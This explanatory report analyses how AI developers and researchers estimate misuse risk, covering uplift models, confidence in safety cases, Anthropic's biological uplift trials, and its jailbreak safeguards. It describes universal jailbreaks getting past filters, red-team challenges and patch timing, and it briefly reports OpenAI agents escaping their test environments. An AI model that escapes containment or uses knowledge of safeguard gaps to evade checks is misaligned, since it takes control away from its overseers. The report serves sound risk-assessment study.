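Suppose that AI doubles the chance of success in the worked example and raises the number of attempts by half, so that total risk triples from $1 million to $3 million. If the chance of success changes first, it adds $1 million, and the attempts then add another $1 million. If the attempts change first, they add $0.5 million, and the chance of success then adds $1.5 million. Averaged over the two orders, the chance of success accounts for $1.25 million of the $2 million increase, or 62.5%. Murray and colleagues used logarithms, where the order makes no difference and each factor's contribution is the logarithm of the multiple by which it rose. By that method, the chance of success accounts for about 63%.

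No factor was the main driver of risk in every scenario, and a factor that was crucial in one was often insignificant in another or even reduced the risk. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The rationale generated by the language model that supplied most of the estimates was that more attacks would draw more police attention and that attackers lacked the infrastructure for them. Among the steps that determine the chance of success, five kinds had more influence than the rest, including getting into a network and moving from machine to machine. Getting in was one of the most important steps in many scenarios but had a negative contribution in others.

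Some of the negative contributions look like artifacts of the method. Four scenarios had factors that appeared to fall when attackers got AI, and in the scenario of espionage by a leading state, all four factors fell at the 2025 level of capability. The researchers partly attribute these decreases, like the drop in total risk with AI in two scenarios, to the language model's narrower ranges, which lowered the means.

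The same thing could happen to the developer. Suppose its experts' best guess is 10 attempts a year with or without the model, but their range is 1 to 40 without it and 5 to 15 with it. The added risk, calculated from the means of those ranges, is $0.65 million. If the experts had used the wider range both times, it would have been $1.35 million. A sensitivity analysis of the four best guesses would miss this twofold difference.

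### Changing the form of the model

A third analysis keeps the numbers and changes the formula. The next table uses the developer's original best guesses throughout.

| Assumption about the world | Added risk |
|---|---|
| AI raises only the chance of success | $1 million |
| AI also raises the damage per success by half | $2 million |
| The release also doubles the number of attempts | $3 million |
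| Attackers without this model would use an equally helpful rival | $0 |

The first assumption is the developer's own. Under the second, the added risk is exactly at the limit. Under the third, the developer has to hold the model back. Under the last, releasing the model makes no difference.

These differences shift the whole distribution, though they may look small beside an interval that runs up to $37 million. With the full ranges for all four inputs, a release that doubles the number of attempts raises the mean from $11 million to about $29 million and the chance of exceeding the limit from 38% to about 59%. Learning the exact chance of success moved the chance of exceeding the limit by only four percentage points.

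The developer could give each formula a weight and average the results. With half the weight on the original ($11 million), a quarter on the doubling of attempts ($29 million) and a quarter on the equally helpful rival (zero), the mean is about $13 million. Reporting only this average, which is close to the original estimate, would hide how much the formulas disagree, and any formula that nobody thought of would get a weight of zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, saying that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach to modelling.

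Nobody has yet varied several structural choices in their published models. The researchers left out a factor for the chance that safeguards stop an attacker, because determined attackers can still get past the safeguards of leading models, but they note that this factor will matter more as safeguards improve. The choice of capability test may matter too. Experts' estimates of AI's effect rose more steeply with problem difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench. The researchers could not tell whether BountyBench is more relevant to real attacks or simply covers a wider range of difficulty. They suggest repeating the elicitation with different tests to see how the estimates change.

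### When safeguards fail suddenly

Clymer and colleagues used their uplift model to examine the effect of one change, the sudden loss of the safeguards. In their simulation, novices start attempts at random times while the assistant is available. At a chosen moment, the safeguards fail because of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the assistant to answer any harmful request. The researchers ran the simulation many times and combined the results to see how the yearly risk changed.

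In the model, risk was steady while the safeguards worked, rose quickly after the jailbreak appeared, and then levelled off at a higher value. It took three months to cross the threshold T, because novices need a long time to prepare an attack and the extra help is slow to produce successes. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the developer's promised one-month limit for correcting a dangerous deployment is short enough, since the developer can restrict access to the assistant if nothing else works. That leaves the developer at most two months to notice the problem.

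The three-month margin depends on the inputs of the uplift model: how fast novices progress with and without help, how long they persist, how many attempts there are, how much damage a success does, and how far the risk was below T when the safeguards failed. It also depends on three further assumptions:

- Without working safeguards, the assistant behaves exactly like one that never had any.
- How fast an attacker's chance of success grows depends only on the current chance and on which assistant is available.
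- The jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack, or when.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, because news of a jailbreak that works on everything might attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The safety case uses expert assessment as evidence that these assumptions are cautious.

A rough version of the simulation for the worked example shows how easily the margin could change. Suppose the chance of success would be 0.5% without safeguards, which would eventually bring the added risk to $4 million. If the added risk rises from $1 million to that level in a straight line over nine months, it crosses the $2 million limit after three months. If the chance without safeguards is 1%, the added risk rises toward $9 million and crosses the limit after about five weeks. If it also starts at $1.5 million, it crosses in about 18 days, before the month is up.

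Clymer and colleagues give the parameter values behind their result on a companion website, where readers can explore the model. The paper reports the margin for one set of values and does not vary them systematically. The researchers call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and advise caution wherever a safety case is very sensitive to its details. Their conclusion would survive some error, since the developer needs a margin of one month plus the time it takes to notice the problem, but the paper does not show how much error it would survive.

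### Confidence in the whole argument

A developer could also be wrong about a part of its safety case outside the uplift model. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put a number on the chance of this. They took a small part of a safety case about hacking, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. The claim depends on three others: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five days, and they take the system offline within one more day.

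The researchers gave each of the three a probability of being true given the evidence, and a second probability for a condition on which the evidence depends. A seventh probability covered the reasoning that joins the three. They then combined the seven in two ways:

$$\text{product} = \prod_{i=1}^{7} p_i, \qquad \text{sum of doubts} = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{7} (1 - p_i)$$

Multiplying the seven probabilities assumes that the claims are independent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives the lowest confidence consistent with those probabilities, however the claims are related. With illustrative probabilities, multiplying gave 0.2 and subtracting gave a negative number, which Barrett and colleagues rounded up to 0. To reach 95% confidence by either method, each claim would need a probability of about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult for any of the seven,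 which are only a fragment of a full safety case.

The researchers also used the calculation as a sensitivity analysis, to decide which doubts a developer should investigate first. In their illustration, settling one doubt would raise a probability from 0.6 to 0.85, and settling another would raise a different probability from 0.8 to 0.9. Under the product method, the first would raise overall confidence by about 42% and the second by 12.5%. This comparison can be useful even if nobody believes the absolute figures, though the researchers would also consider other factors, such as how much work each doubt requires.

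The absolute figures are seriously flawed because each added claim that is less than certain lowers the total, so a more thorough safety case tends to score worse than a careless one. The claims are also unlikely to be independent, since all three may depend on the same staff and budget.

#### Implausible results

Safety engineers faced these difficulties well before anyone wrote safety cases for AI. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report by Graydon and Holloway (2016), reviewed twelve techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Most proposers had shown only that their technique gave a sensible answer in their own example. Graydon and Holloway reproduced those examples where they could, then changed them slightly to see whether the answers stayed sensible. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve.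 The other three could not be tested this way because their proposers had given no suitable example.

One argument that a system was safe depended on a complete list of its hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from about 90.0% to 86.4%. Other techniques could hide one very weak claim among many strong ones. The result can also depend on how an analyst divides up the claims. Averaging one claim at 95% and another at 50% gives 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten smaller claims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%.

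Graydon and Holloway concluded that such techniques need more validation before they are used to decide whether to put a critical system into service. Feakins, Habli and Morgan expect in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will be hard to apply to advanced AI because its behaviour is so uncertain.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the two methods that Barrett and colleagues applied, no longer advise using the product or the sum of doubts in general. They explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) that both give very low values that have little to do with how good the argument is. Their new method combines claims in different ways depending on how they support the conclusion. For example, claims that cover separate parts of a problem go into a weighted average, while different kinds of evidence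 for the same thing can reinforce one another.

They argue that the new method avoids the implausible results because assessors first have to judge whether the argument is logically sound. Someone who was only 0.01% sure of the hazard list would reject the argument before calculating anything. They call the example of the split claims contrived, since evidence from a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than evidence from the whole campaign. But the new method is also not very sensitive to one weak claim among many, so it relies on the assessors to find the weakness beforehand, when they make an unquantified judgement about whether the argument is sound.

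The method used to combine probabilities can matter more than the probabilities. If seven claims each have a 95% probability, multiplying the probabilities gives an overall confidence of 70%, adding up the doubts and subtracting them from 100% gives 65%, and averaging gives 95%. For Barrett and colleagues' seven-day claim, the product is probably closer to the truth than the average, because a delay at any of the three stages could cause the deadline to be missed.

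Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a way to bring confidence into the risk figure itself:

$$R = P_{\text{ok}} \times R_{\text{ok}} + (1 - P_{\text{ok}}) \times R_{\neg\text{ok}}$$

*P*<sub>ok</sub> is the probability that the argument is correct, *R*<sub>ok</sub> is the risk if it is, and *R*<sub>¬ok</sub> is the risk if it is not. Suppose the developer in the worked example accepts its figure of $1 million if its safety case is correct, but is only 90% sure that it is, and the added risk would be $20 million if it were wrong. The combined figure is $2.9 million, which is over the limit. The developer would have to be about 95% sure of its safety case to release the model. If the added risk with a wrong safety case were $4 million instead, it would need to be 67% sure. Neither the trials nor the uplift model provides a value for *R*<sub>¬ok</sub>, so the developer would have to ask its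 experts for another guess.

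## How developers have used uplift figures in release decisions

The developer in the worked example calculates the added harm and compares it with a limit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead set limits on the uplift factor and measured it in small trials. In 2025 one result fell just under a limit, and the company had to decide how much protection the model needed.

### The planning trials

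The trials tested planning and involved no laboratory work. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric that Anthropic did not publish. Two earlier trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a similar design.

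| Model and participants | Average score without the model | Average score with it | Uplift factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | About 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic staff | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | About 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, outside participants | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4, outside participants | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

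No participant in any of these trials wrote a plan without critical failures.

Anthropic compared the uplift factors with two cut-offs. A factor of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and a factor of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Both numbers appear in the earlier system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where Anthropic attributes them to "further threat analysis" without showing a calculation. Before those trials, the company had registered different thresholds, based on the average score of the group with the model. A score of 80% would indicate dangerous capability, and a score below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong.

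A cut-off on the uplift factor contains a hidden estimate of everything else in the risk formula. Rearranging the formula from the worked example gives

$$\text{highest acceptable factor} = 1 + \frac{\text{risk threshold}}{\text{baseline risk}}$$

For the developer in the worked example, that is 3. If Anthropic derived its lower cut-off this way, 2.8 means it would accept added harm of up to 1.8 times the baseline risk. But if the true baseline risk were twice Anthropic's estimate, the cut-off would be 1.9, and Claude Opus 4 would be well over it. Experts can easily be wrong about baseline risk by a factor of 2, so the decimal in 2.8 is hard to justify. Anthropic mentions a probabilistic model for relating trial results to real-world risk, but neither system card sets it out.

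#### Scores and chances of success

The cut-offs were meant for a "real-world" trial, but Anthropic applied them to written plans. It called this conservative because a real attacker also needs materials, practical skill and persistence. The randomized laboratory trial with 153 novices gives this reasoning some support, since it found much less uplift than tests on paper or on a computer.

However, the formula requires the ratio of two probabilities of success, and the trials measured the ratio of two average scores. Suppose an attack needs three independent things to go right, and a participant's chance of getting each one right equals the average score. An average score of 25% would then give a 1.6% chance of getting all three right, and an average score of 63% would give a 25% chance, so the uplift factor would be 16 instead of 2.5. The ratio can't be calculated from the share of flawless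 plans either, because no group produced any.

If scores stop at 100%, no model could reach the upper cut-off, however dangerous it was, because five times a baseline of 25% is 125%. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research organisation Epoch AI point this out in their review of AI companies' biological tests, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). Anthropic gave an alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not define the term. If it means the difference between the two groups' scores, a model could not reach that cut-off either, because the largest possible difference is 0.75. If it means the score of the group with the model, the cut-off is the same as the old 80% mark.

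#### How far chance could have moved the factor

Anthropic's account of the Opus 4 trial does not define the ± figures. They could be the standard deviation of individual scores, or the margin of a 95% confidence interval for the average. (They are unlikely to be standard errors, since scores would then have to be almost all close to 0% or 100%.) An approximate 95% interval for the factor comes from the same formula as the one for the laboratory trial, but with

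$$s = \sqrt{\left(\frac{e_1}{m_1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{e_0}{m_0}\right)^2}$$

Here *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> are the average scores with and without the model, and *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>0</sub> are their standard errors. With nine people in each group, the intervals are as follows.

| Meaning of ± | Claude Opus 4 (2.53) | Claude Sonnet 4 (1.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
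| 95% margin for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |

On either reading of the ±, the trial could not show whether the factor for Opus 4 was above or below 2.8, though it made a factor of 5 unlikely. If the ± is a standard deviation and the true factor was 2.8, a trial of this size would still give a factor of 2.53 or less about three times in ten. In a control group of eight, the factor would have been 2.8 if one person who scored 25% had scored 5% instead, because the group's average would have been 22.5%.

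The grading rubric affects the uplift factor as much as chance does. Deloitte's updated rubric lowered the factor for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from about 2.1 to 1.53, but the cut-offs stayed at 2.8 and 5. If the old rubric had raised the factor for Opus 4 in the same proportion, that factor would have been about 3.5, which is between the two cut-offs.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's safety policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. A model needs level 3 protections if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections and Claude Sonnet 4 with level 2. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the level 3 threshold, but had not concluded that the model had done so.

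Applying the lower cut-off mechanically would have given a different answer, because 2.53 is below 2.8. Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close" that it could not exclude the danger, which amounts to adding a safety margin of unstated size. Given the intervals above, this seems sensible. The choice was also easier than the one in the worked example, because Anthropic would release the model in either case and was deciding between two levels of protection. The stronger filters block only a narrow range of topics, so using them unnecessarily would cost some money and inconvenience some biologists.

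The trial was one of several tests, which gave mixed results. Deloitte's experts found substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, though the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. On two automated virology tests, a score below 50% would have ruled the danger out and a score above 80% would have indicated it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. It beat the experts on 17 of 33 knowledge questions, far short of the limit of 27 and one fewer than the two Claude models before it. Anthropic did not publish a rule for combining these results. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and the chief executive made the decision.

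Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely right but the evidence was weak. They found that multiple-choice and similar automatically graded tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A low score on such a test is reassuring, but a high score is ambiguous because answering questions leaves out most of what an attacker has to do. Human trials like Anthropic's are more realistic, but outsiders can't judge them without the rubric or the range of possible scores. Some secrecy is reasonable because details could help attackers, but knowing whether a score can exceed 100% seems unlikely to help them.

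They also raise a problem of incentives, since a company that tests its own model has a reason to test it lightly to avoid the extra work and delay that a worrying result brings. In this case, Anthropic's tests led it to take on that extra work, and it had published more than its competitors. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, so most had no uplift factor to dispute. OpenAI and Meta had run trials on earlier models.

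### The argument that the safeguards suffice

After deciding that Opus 4 needed level 3 protections, Anthropic had to show that the model had them. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the closest real counterpart to AISI's example safety case, but takes a different approach. Anthropic writes that the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics" and that confident statements about expected damage are not yet feasible. It instead uses a largely qualitative standard, which requires it to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help someone obtain such weapons and to put significant obstacles in those paths.

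The published version therefore gives no number of attackers, chance of success or expected harm. Anthropic says a change in the number of potential attackers is one of the things that would make it reconsider its argument, but does not say what it believes that number to be. It defines the relevant harm as the increase over a world with only the tools of 2023. This baseline prevents a company from arguing that its model adds nothing when a rival's model is just as helpful.

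Anthropic's main concern is a universal jailbreak that anyone can find on the internet. It assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a trick that works once or twice would not be enough. The supporting numbers come mostly from tests of the filters:

- In a public challenge on an earlier version of the filters, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions, but only four answered all eight. Those four needed an estimated 33 hours at least, and 50 on average.
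- The filters for the release blocked 99.7% of attempts that used known jailbreak techniques on 25 harmful biology questions.
- Retraining on reported jailbreaks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%.

In a project that lasts months, fifty hours of work would barely slow down an attacker with the skills of those four people, and others could use a published jailbreak without repeating that work. Most of the protection therefore has to come from Anthropic finding jailbreaks and blocking them quickly. The company pays up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and monitors forums and black markets for others.

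#### One day in five to ten

Anthropic makes one forecast that could go into an uplift model. It expects highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on one day in five to ten, or less. That share is the number of new jailbreaks per day multiplied by the number of days each one lasts. Anthropic expects that it can often adjust its filters within one to ten days, so the forecast is consistent with a new jailbreak every five days that lasts one day, or one every hundred days that lasts ten. Anthropic does not publish a separate estimate of how often jailbreaks appear.

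The forecast also does not translate directly into a reduction in risk. Suppose the worked example's model would add $4 million of expected harm a year with no safeguards. Multiplying by one-fifth gives $0.8 million, comfortably under the limit. But if attackers can save their questions for the days when a jailbreak works, the added risk stays closer to $4 million. If they need help every day for months, a jailbreak that lasts a few days is nearly useless to them, and the added risk is much smaller than $0.8 million. Anthropic leans towards the second view but acknowledges that it is uncertain.

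Six further routes, such as buying a secret jailbreak, stealing the model or abusing a trusted customer's account, are rated "unlikely". Verbal ratings avoid false precision, but they cannot be combined into an overall probability. If each of the six routes had a 5% chance of being open to a given attacker, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one was open would be 26%. At 1% each, it would be 6%.

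Anthropic also ran a trial whose three groups correspond closely to the three curves in AISI's formula. It divided 24 novices equally among internet access only (*p*<sub>none</sub>), a model without safeguards (*p*<sub>pre</sub>), and a safeguarded model with a jailbreak that an expert had found (*p*<sub>post</sub>, in the case where the safeguards have failed). The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, which suggests that the jailbreak had made the model's answers much worse.

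The sample was too small to show that the jailbreak gave no help. If scores varied as much as in the Opus 4 trial, with a standard deviation of 13 points, a comparison of two groups of eight people would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 20 points. It could easily have missed a smaller but still worrying gain. Technical problems had also delayed the jailbreak group, so Anthropic gave it an extra day. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks weaken a model as much.

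### Determinations in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain known weapons. It meets CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to develop a new one. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that the models met CB-1 but not CB-2, and added protections against both kinds of risk.

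The evidence on CB-2 has been mostly expert judgement. *CB Threat Models*, part of a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, explains the "not crossed" judgement on CB-2. The model favoured complicated approaches over practical ones and could not reliably tell workable plans from unworkable ones. *Section 2* of the same summary reports a virology trial in which participants using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6.

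A plan with four critical failures still fails, so a risk formula needs the chance of a plan with none. If failures occurred independently and at random, reducing the average from 6.6 to 4.3, a fall of about a third, would raise that chance from about 0.14% to 1.4%, a tenfold increase. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, so the true multiple could be quite different. The apparent uplift can still depend heavily on which measure a developer puts in its system card.

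Anthropic made the same CB-2 determination for Claude Mythos 5.1. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that the model probably does not meet the threshold but criticised how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Third parties examined a near-final version of the model for other dangers, such as acting without human control, but Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risk.

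The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, which compared the model with people at designing RNA sequences, understated the model's ability. People could spend two to three hours on the task, so each human attempt cost $300 to $750 at the $150 to $250 an hour that the reviewers assumed for a specialist's time. The model had two hours of tool use and a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), worth about $50. A model that does better with a larger budget would score too low under these limits, and a low score counts as evidence that it has not crossed the threshold.

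#### Distant thresholds

A broader objection is that thresholds such as CB-2 make "not crossed" the easier conclusion. All the evidence is indirect, because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people to build and release a new weapon. A developer needs evidence about every stage of the process to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but one missing or doubtful stage is enough to conclude that it has not. Suppose there are seven stages, and the evidence gives a 90% chance that the model can help sufficiently with each. If the stages are independent, the chance that it can help sufficiently with all seven is 48%, so "not crossed" is the more likely answer even though the model very probably can help with any given stage.

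Developers can add protections before a model crosses the threshold, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But then the protections depend on the company's discretion, and nobody outside knows in advance what will trigger them. The proposed remedy is a set of intermediate warning levels, which would trigger protections when a model removes particular obstacles. Developers would tie these levels to measurable results, such as how long participants take or how much human correction the model needs.

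The Opus 4 decision suggests that where the burden of proof falls matters more than how far away the threshold is. In that decision, Anthropic asked whether it could rule the danger out, so a gap in the evidence counted in favour of protection. An uplift factor of 2.8 on a planning trial was already a kind of intermediate warning level. New levels would raise the same question of how anyone arrived at the number.

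### OpenAI and safety cases

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. This rule contains no harm figure. A group of senior staff advises on what is sufficient, and the company's leaders decide.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI made the proposal in September 2026, after several incidents in which its agents had escaped their test environments. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and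 complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

The proposal concerns models that act against their developers' intentions, so it would not settle a question about misuse. Its guidelines cover containment, monitoring and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that OpenAI limited them to training and left out internal and external deployment. By 18 November the company had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes it has introduced and describes a safety review at each stage from research to public release.

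A check on 4 December 2026 found no full numerical estimate of misuse harm in the Anthropic and OpenAI documents named in this section, though it did not cover everything developers have published. The closest calculations come from AISI and SaferAI, which are not developers. Anthropic's probabilistic model may contain a full estimate. In a footnote to *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic acknowledges that its staff disagree about how large the risk is and whether it can be meaningfully estimated.

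## The dispute over whether such figures should guide decisions

Anthropic did not publish a harm figure for Claude Opus 4 because it had no solid statistics to base one on. Some researchers agree that the statistics are poor but still want developers to publish a figure. Others think a figure based on poor statistics does damage because people will trust it more than they should. Both camps accept that the numbers are uncertain and mostly disagree about what people do with them.

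### The case for a number

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy, yet they believe that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They intend it for results that are less clear-cut. If getting past the safeguards plainly takes an attacker more time than the assistant's answers would save, experts can conclude without it that the safeguards work.

A numerical estimate also puts different kinds of protection on one scale. Clymer and colleagues point out that their risk model can estimate how much the risk falls when a society makes itself more resilient, for instance by using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. In the worked example, defences that halve the damage per success cut the added risk from $1 million to $0.5 million a year. Safeguards that lower the uplift factor from 2 to 1.5 cut it by the same amount. But the defences also halve the harm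 that would have happened without the AI model, so they save $1 million a year in total, twice as much as the safeguards.

Without a model, though, decision-makers usually rely on the overall judgement of the same experts who supply the model's inputs. The model is least reliable when the test results are not clear-cut. The developer's four best guesses gave an added risk of $1 million when it simply multiplied them and $11 million when it allowed for their ranges, and the limit of $2 million lies between the two. Nobody seems to have checked whether uplift models or experts' overall judgements better predict what later happens.

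SaferAI's researchers defend numerical estimates on different grounds. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing specific values will let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree" and then improve the estimates together. For example, a reader who thinks their chain of fractions for ransomware groups counts too few operators can change that figure and see how much the result changes, which would be impossible if the paper had only called the number of capable groups "moderate". Murray and colleagues also argue that companies that only test what a model can do, and add protections when it can do too much, cannot tell how much those protections reduce the risk.

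Yet the researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this time. One reason is that a language model supplied most of the estimates. Another is that they had to define each of their nine scenarios narrowly to be able to estimate it, while a developer deciding on a release would want to know the change in total cyber risk. They also worry that the experts who checked the baseline values may have leaned towards those values, because they saw a finished model instead of building their own.

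They do consider the results useful for relative and directional questions, such as which kind of attack to guard against first. Ratios are more robust than totals to errors that affect both estimates equally. If experts overstate the damage per attack tenfold both with and without AI, the error cancels out of the ratio of the two risks, although the added risk in dollars is still ten times too high. An error in only one of the estimates does not cancel out. The language model's narrow ranges for the world with AI were probably such an error, and even the direction may be wrong in the two scenarios where AI appeared to lower the risk.

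A third argument is that numbers offer a way to hold companies to account. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the published safety frameworks of five AI companies, the latest from March 2025. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, but the views are their own. None of the frameworks stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating it. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its framework because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues would have accepted a supported claim that the risk was below some percentage as a reason for the omission, but not a lack of understanding.

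They expect the objection that outsiders would call any published number wrong, and reply that this is partly the point. For their purpose, the number only has to be specific enough to challenge. But they also believe that companies have strong incentives to understate the danger, since an honest figure might frighten investors and lawmakers, and those incentives would affect any figure the companies published. Critics could do little with a total alone, so the demand makes most sense if companies also publish the inputs, as SaferAI did for its ransomware estimate.

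### The case against, and how far it reaches misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways: by counting similar past cases, by deducing it from a trusted theory, or by asking people to rely on the forecaster's own judgement. They say extinction by AI has no similar past cases and no such theory, which leaves only judgement, and judgements differ enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers at least a hundred times lower.

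Narayanan and Kapoor describe a spectrum that runs from coin tosses through car accidents and political events to extinction, and different kinds of misuse fall at different points on it. Ransomware against small firms belongs somewhere in the middle, because police, insurers and victims know of thousands of attacks, even if they miss many others. A pandemic that a novice starts on purpose is much closer to the extinction end, though there is a partial record because terrorists have attempted smaller attacks. Gupta and colleagues counted 89 known plots, none of which had caused as many as 100 casualties.

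A simple rule shows how much such a record can support. If an event has not happened in *n* independent attempts, then with 95% confidence its probability per attempt is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

For 89 plots, the upper bound on the success rate is about 3.4%. The record rules out a rate of 10% but is consistent with both 1% and one in a million. In the worked example, the added risk reaches the developer's limit if the baseline chance of success is 0.2% and the model doubles it. Showing from the record alone that the baseline is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 attempts without a success, or 150 years at ten attempts a year.

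The third kind of justification, a forecaster's good judgement, needs a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a track record is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, showing that the other forecaster is better would take on the order of 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another.

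The numbers are so large because very few of the events in the experiment are rare. Someone who can collect many rare events of one kind will find the error much faster. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 break-in attempts a 1% chance, about ten should succeed, and if only one did, the forecast was probably too high. Such a test is possible in principle for common cybercrimes, provided somebody records the failed attempts, but not for pandemics.

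Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, so those who want restrictions have to justify the probabilities behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor limit this argument to public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies. A developer's release decision is a company matter, but the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company. Safety cases therefore require the developer to show that the model is safe enough. A figure too weak to justify a ban is also too weak to reassure the people at risk. A reader commenting on the essay similarly objected that uncertainty could mean the risk is high as well as low, and that policies should also hold up if it turns out to be high.

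The suspected direction of error also differs. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction estimates are probably too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. A developer estimating the misuse risk of its own product is under pressure to produce a low figure.

### Figures that inform a decision without settling it

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two ways to use a limit on expected harm. A company can estimate each model's risk and compare it with the limit. Or it can use the limit in advance to work out how capable a model may be before the company has to act, and then test only for capability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider a limit on harm the more principled standard, but they recommend relying mainly on capability tests for now because estimates of harm are less reliable. If the estimates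 improve, they recommend using the limit more directly.

In the worked example, the limit of $2 million translates into a maximum acceptable uplift factor of 3, and Anthropic's cut-offs may have a similar origin. The advantage of this indirect method is that experts have to estimate the number of attackers before anyone knows the new model's test results, so nobody knows which estimate would permit the release. But the cut-off doesn't show the estimate behind it. If the number of attempts doubled the following year, the correct cut-off would fall from 3 to 2, and a company that had stopped looking at its harm estimate would keep using 3.

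The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also does not require a harm figure. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that the code calls on signatories to model systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Signatories can express the resulting estimates in numbers, words or a mixture of the two.

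Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, looked at how risk models are used in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five industries combine probabilities with requirements that hold regardless of probability. An airliner, for example, must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule, such as never selling a model while a known universal jailbreak works on it. The developer could test for compliance but not prove it, because a model's inner workings come from training rather than design, and few people can interpret them. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove.

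### The reactor safety study

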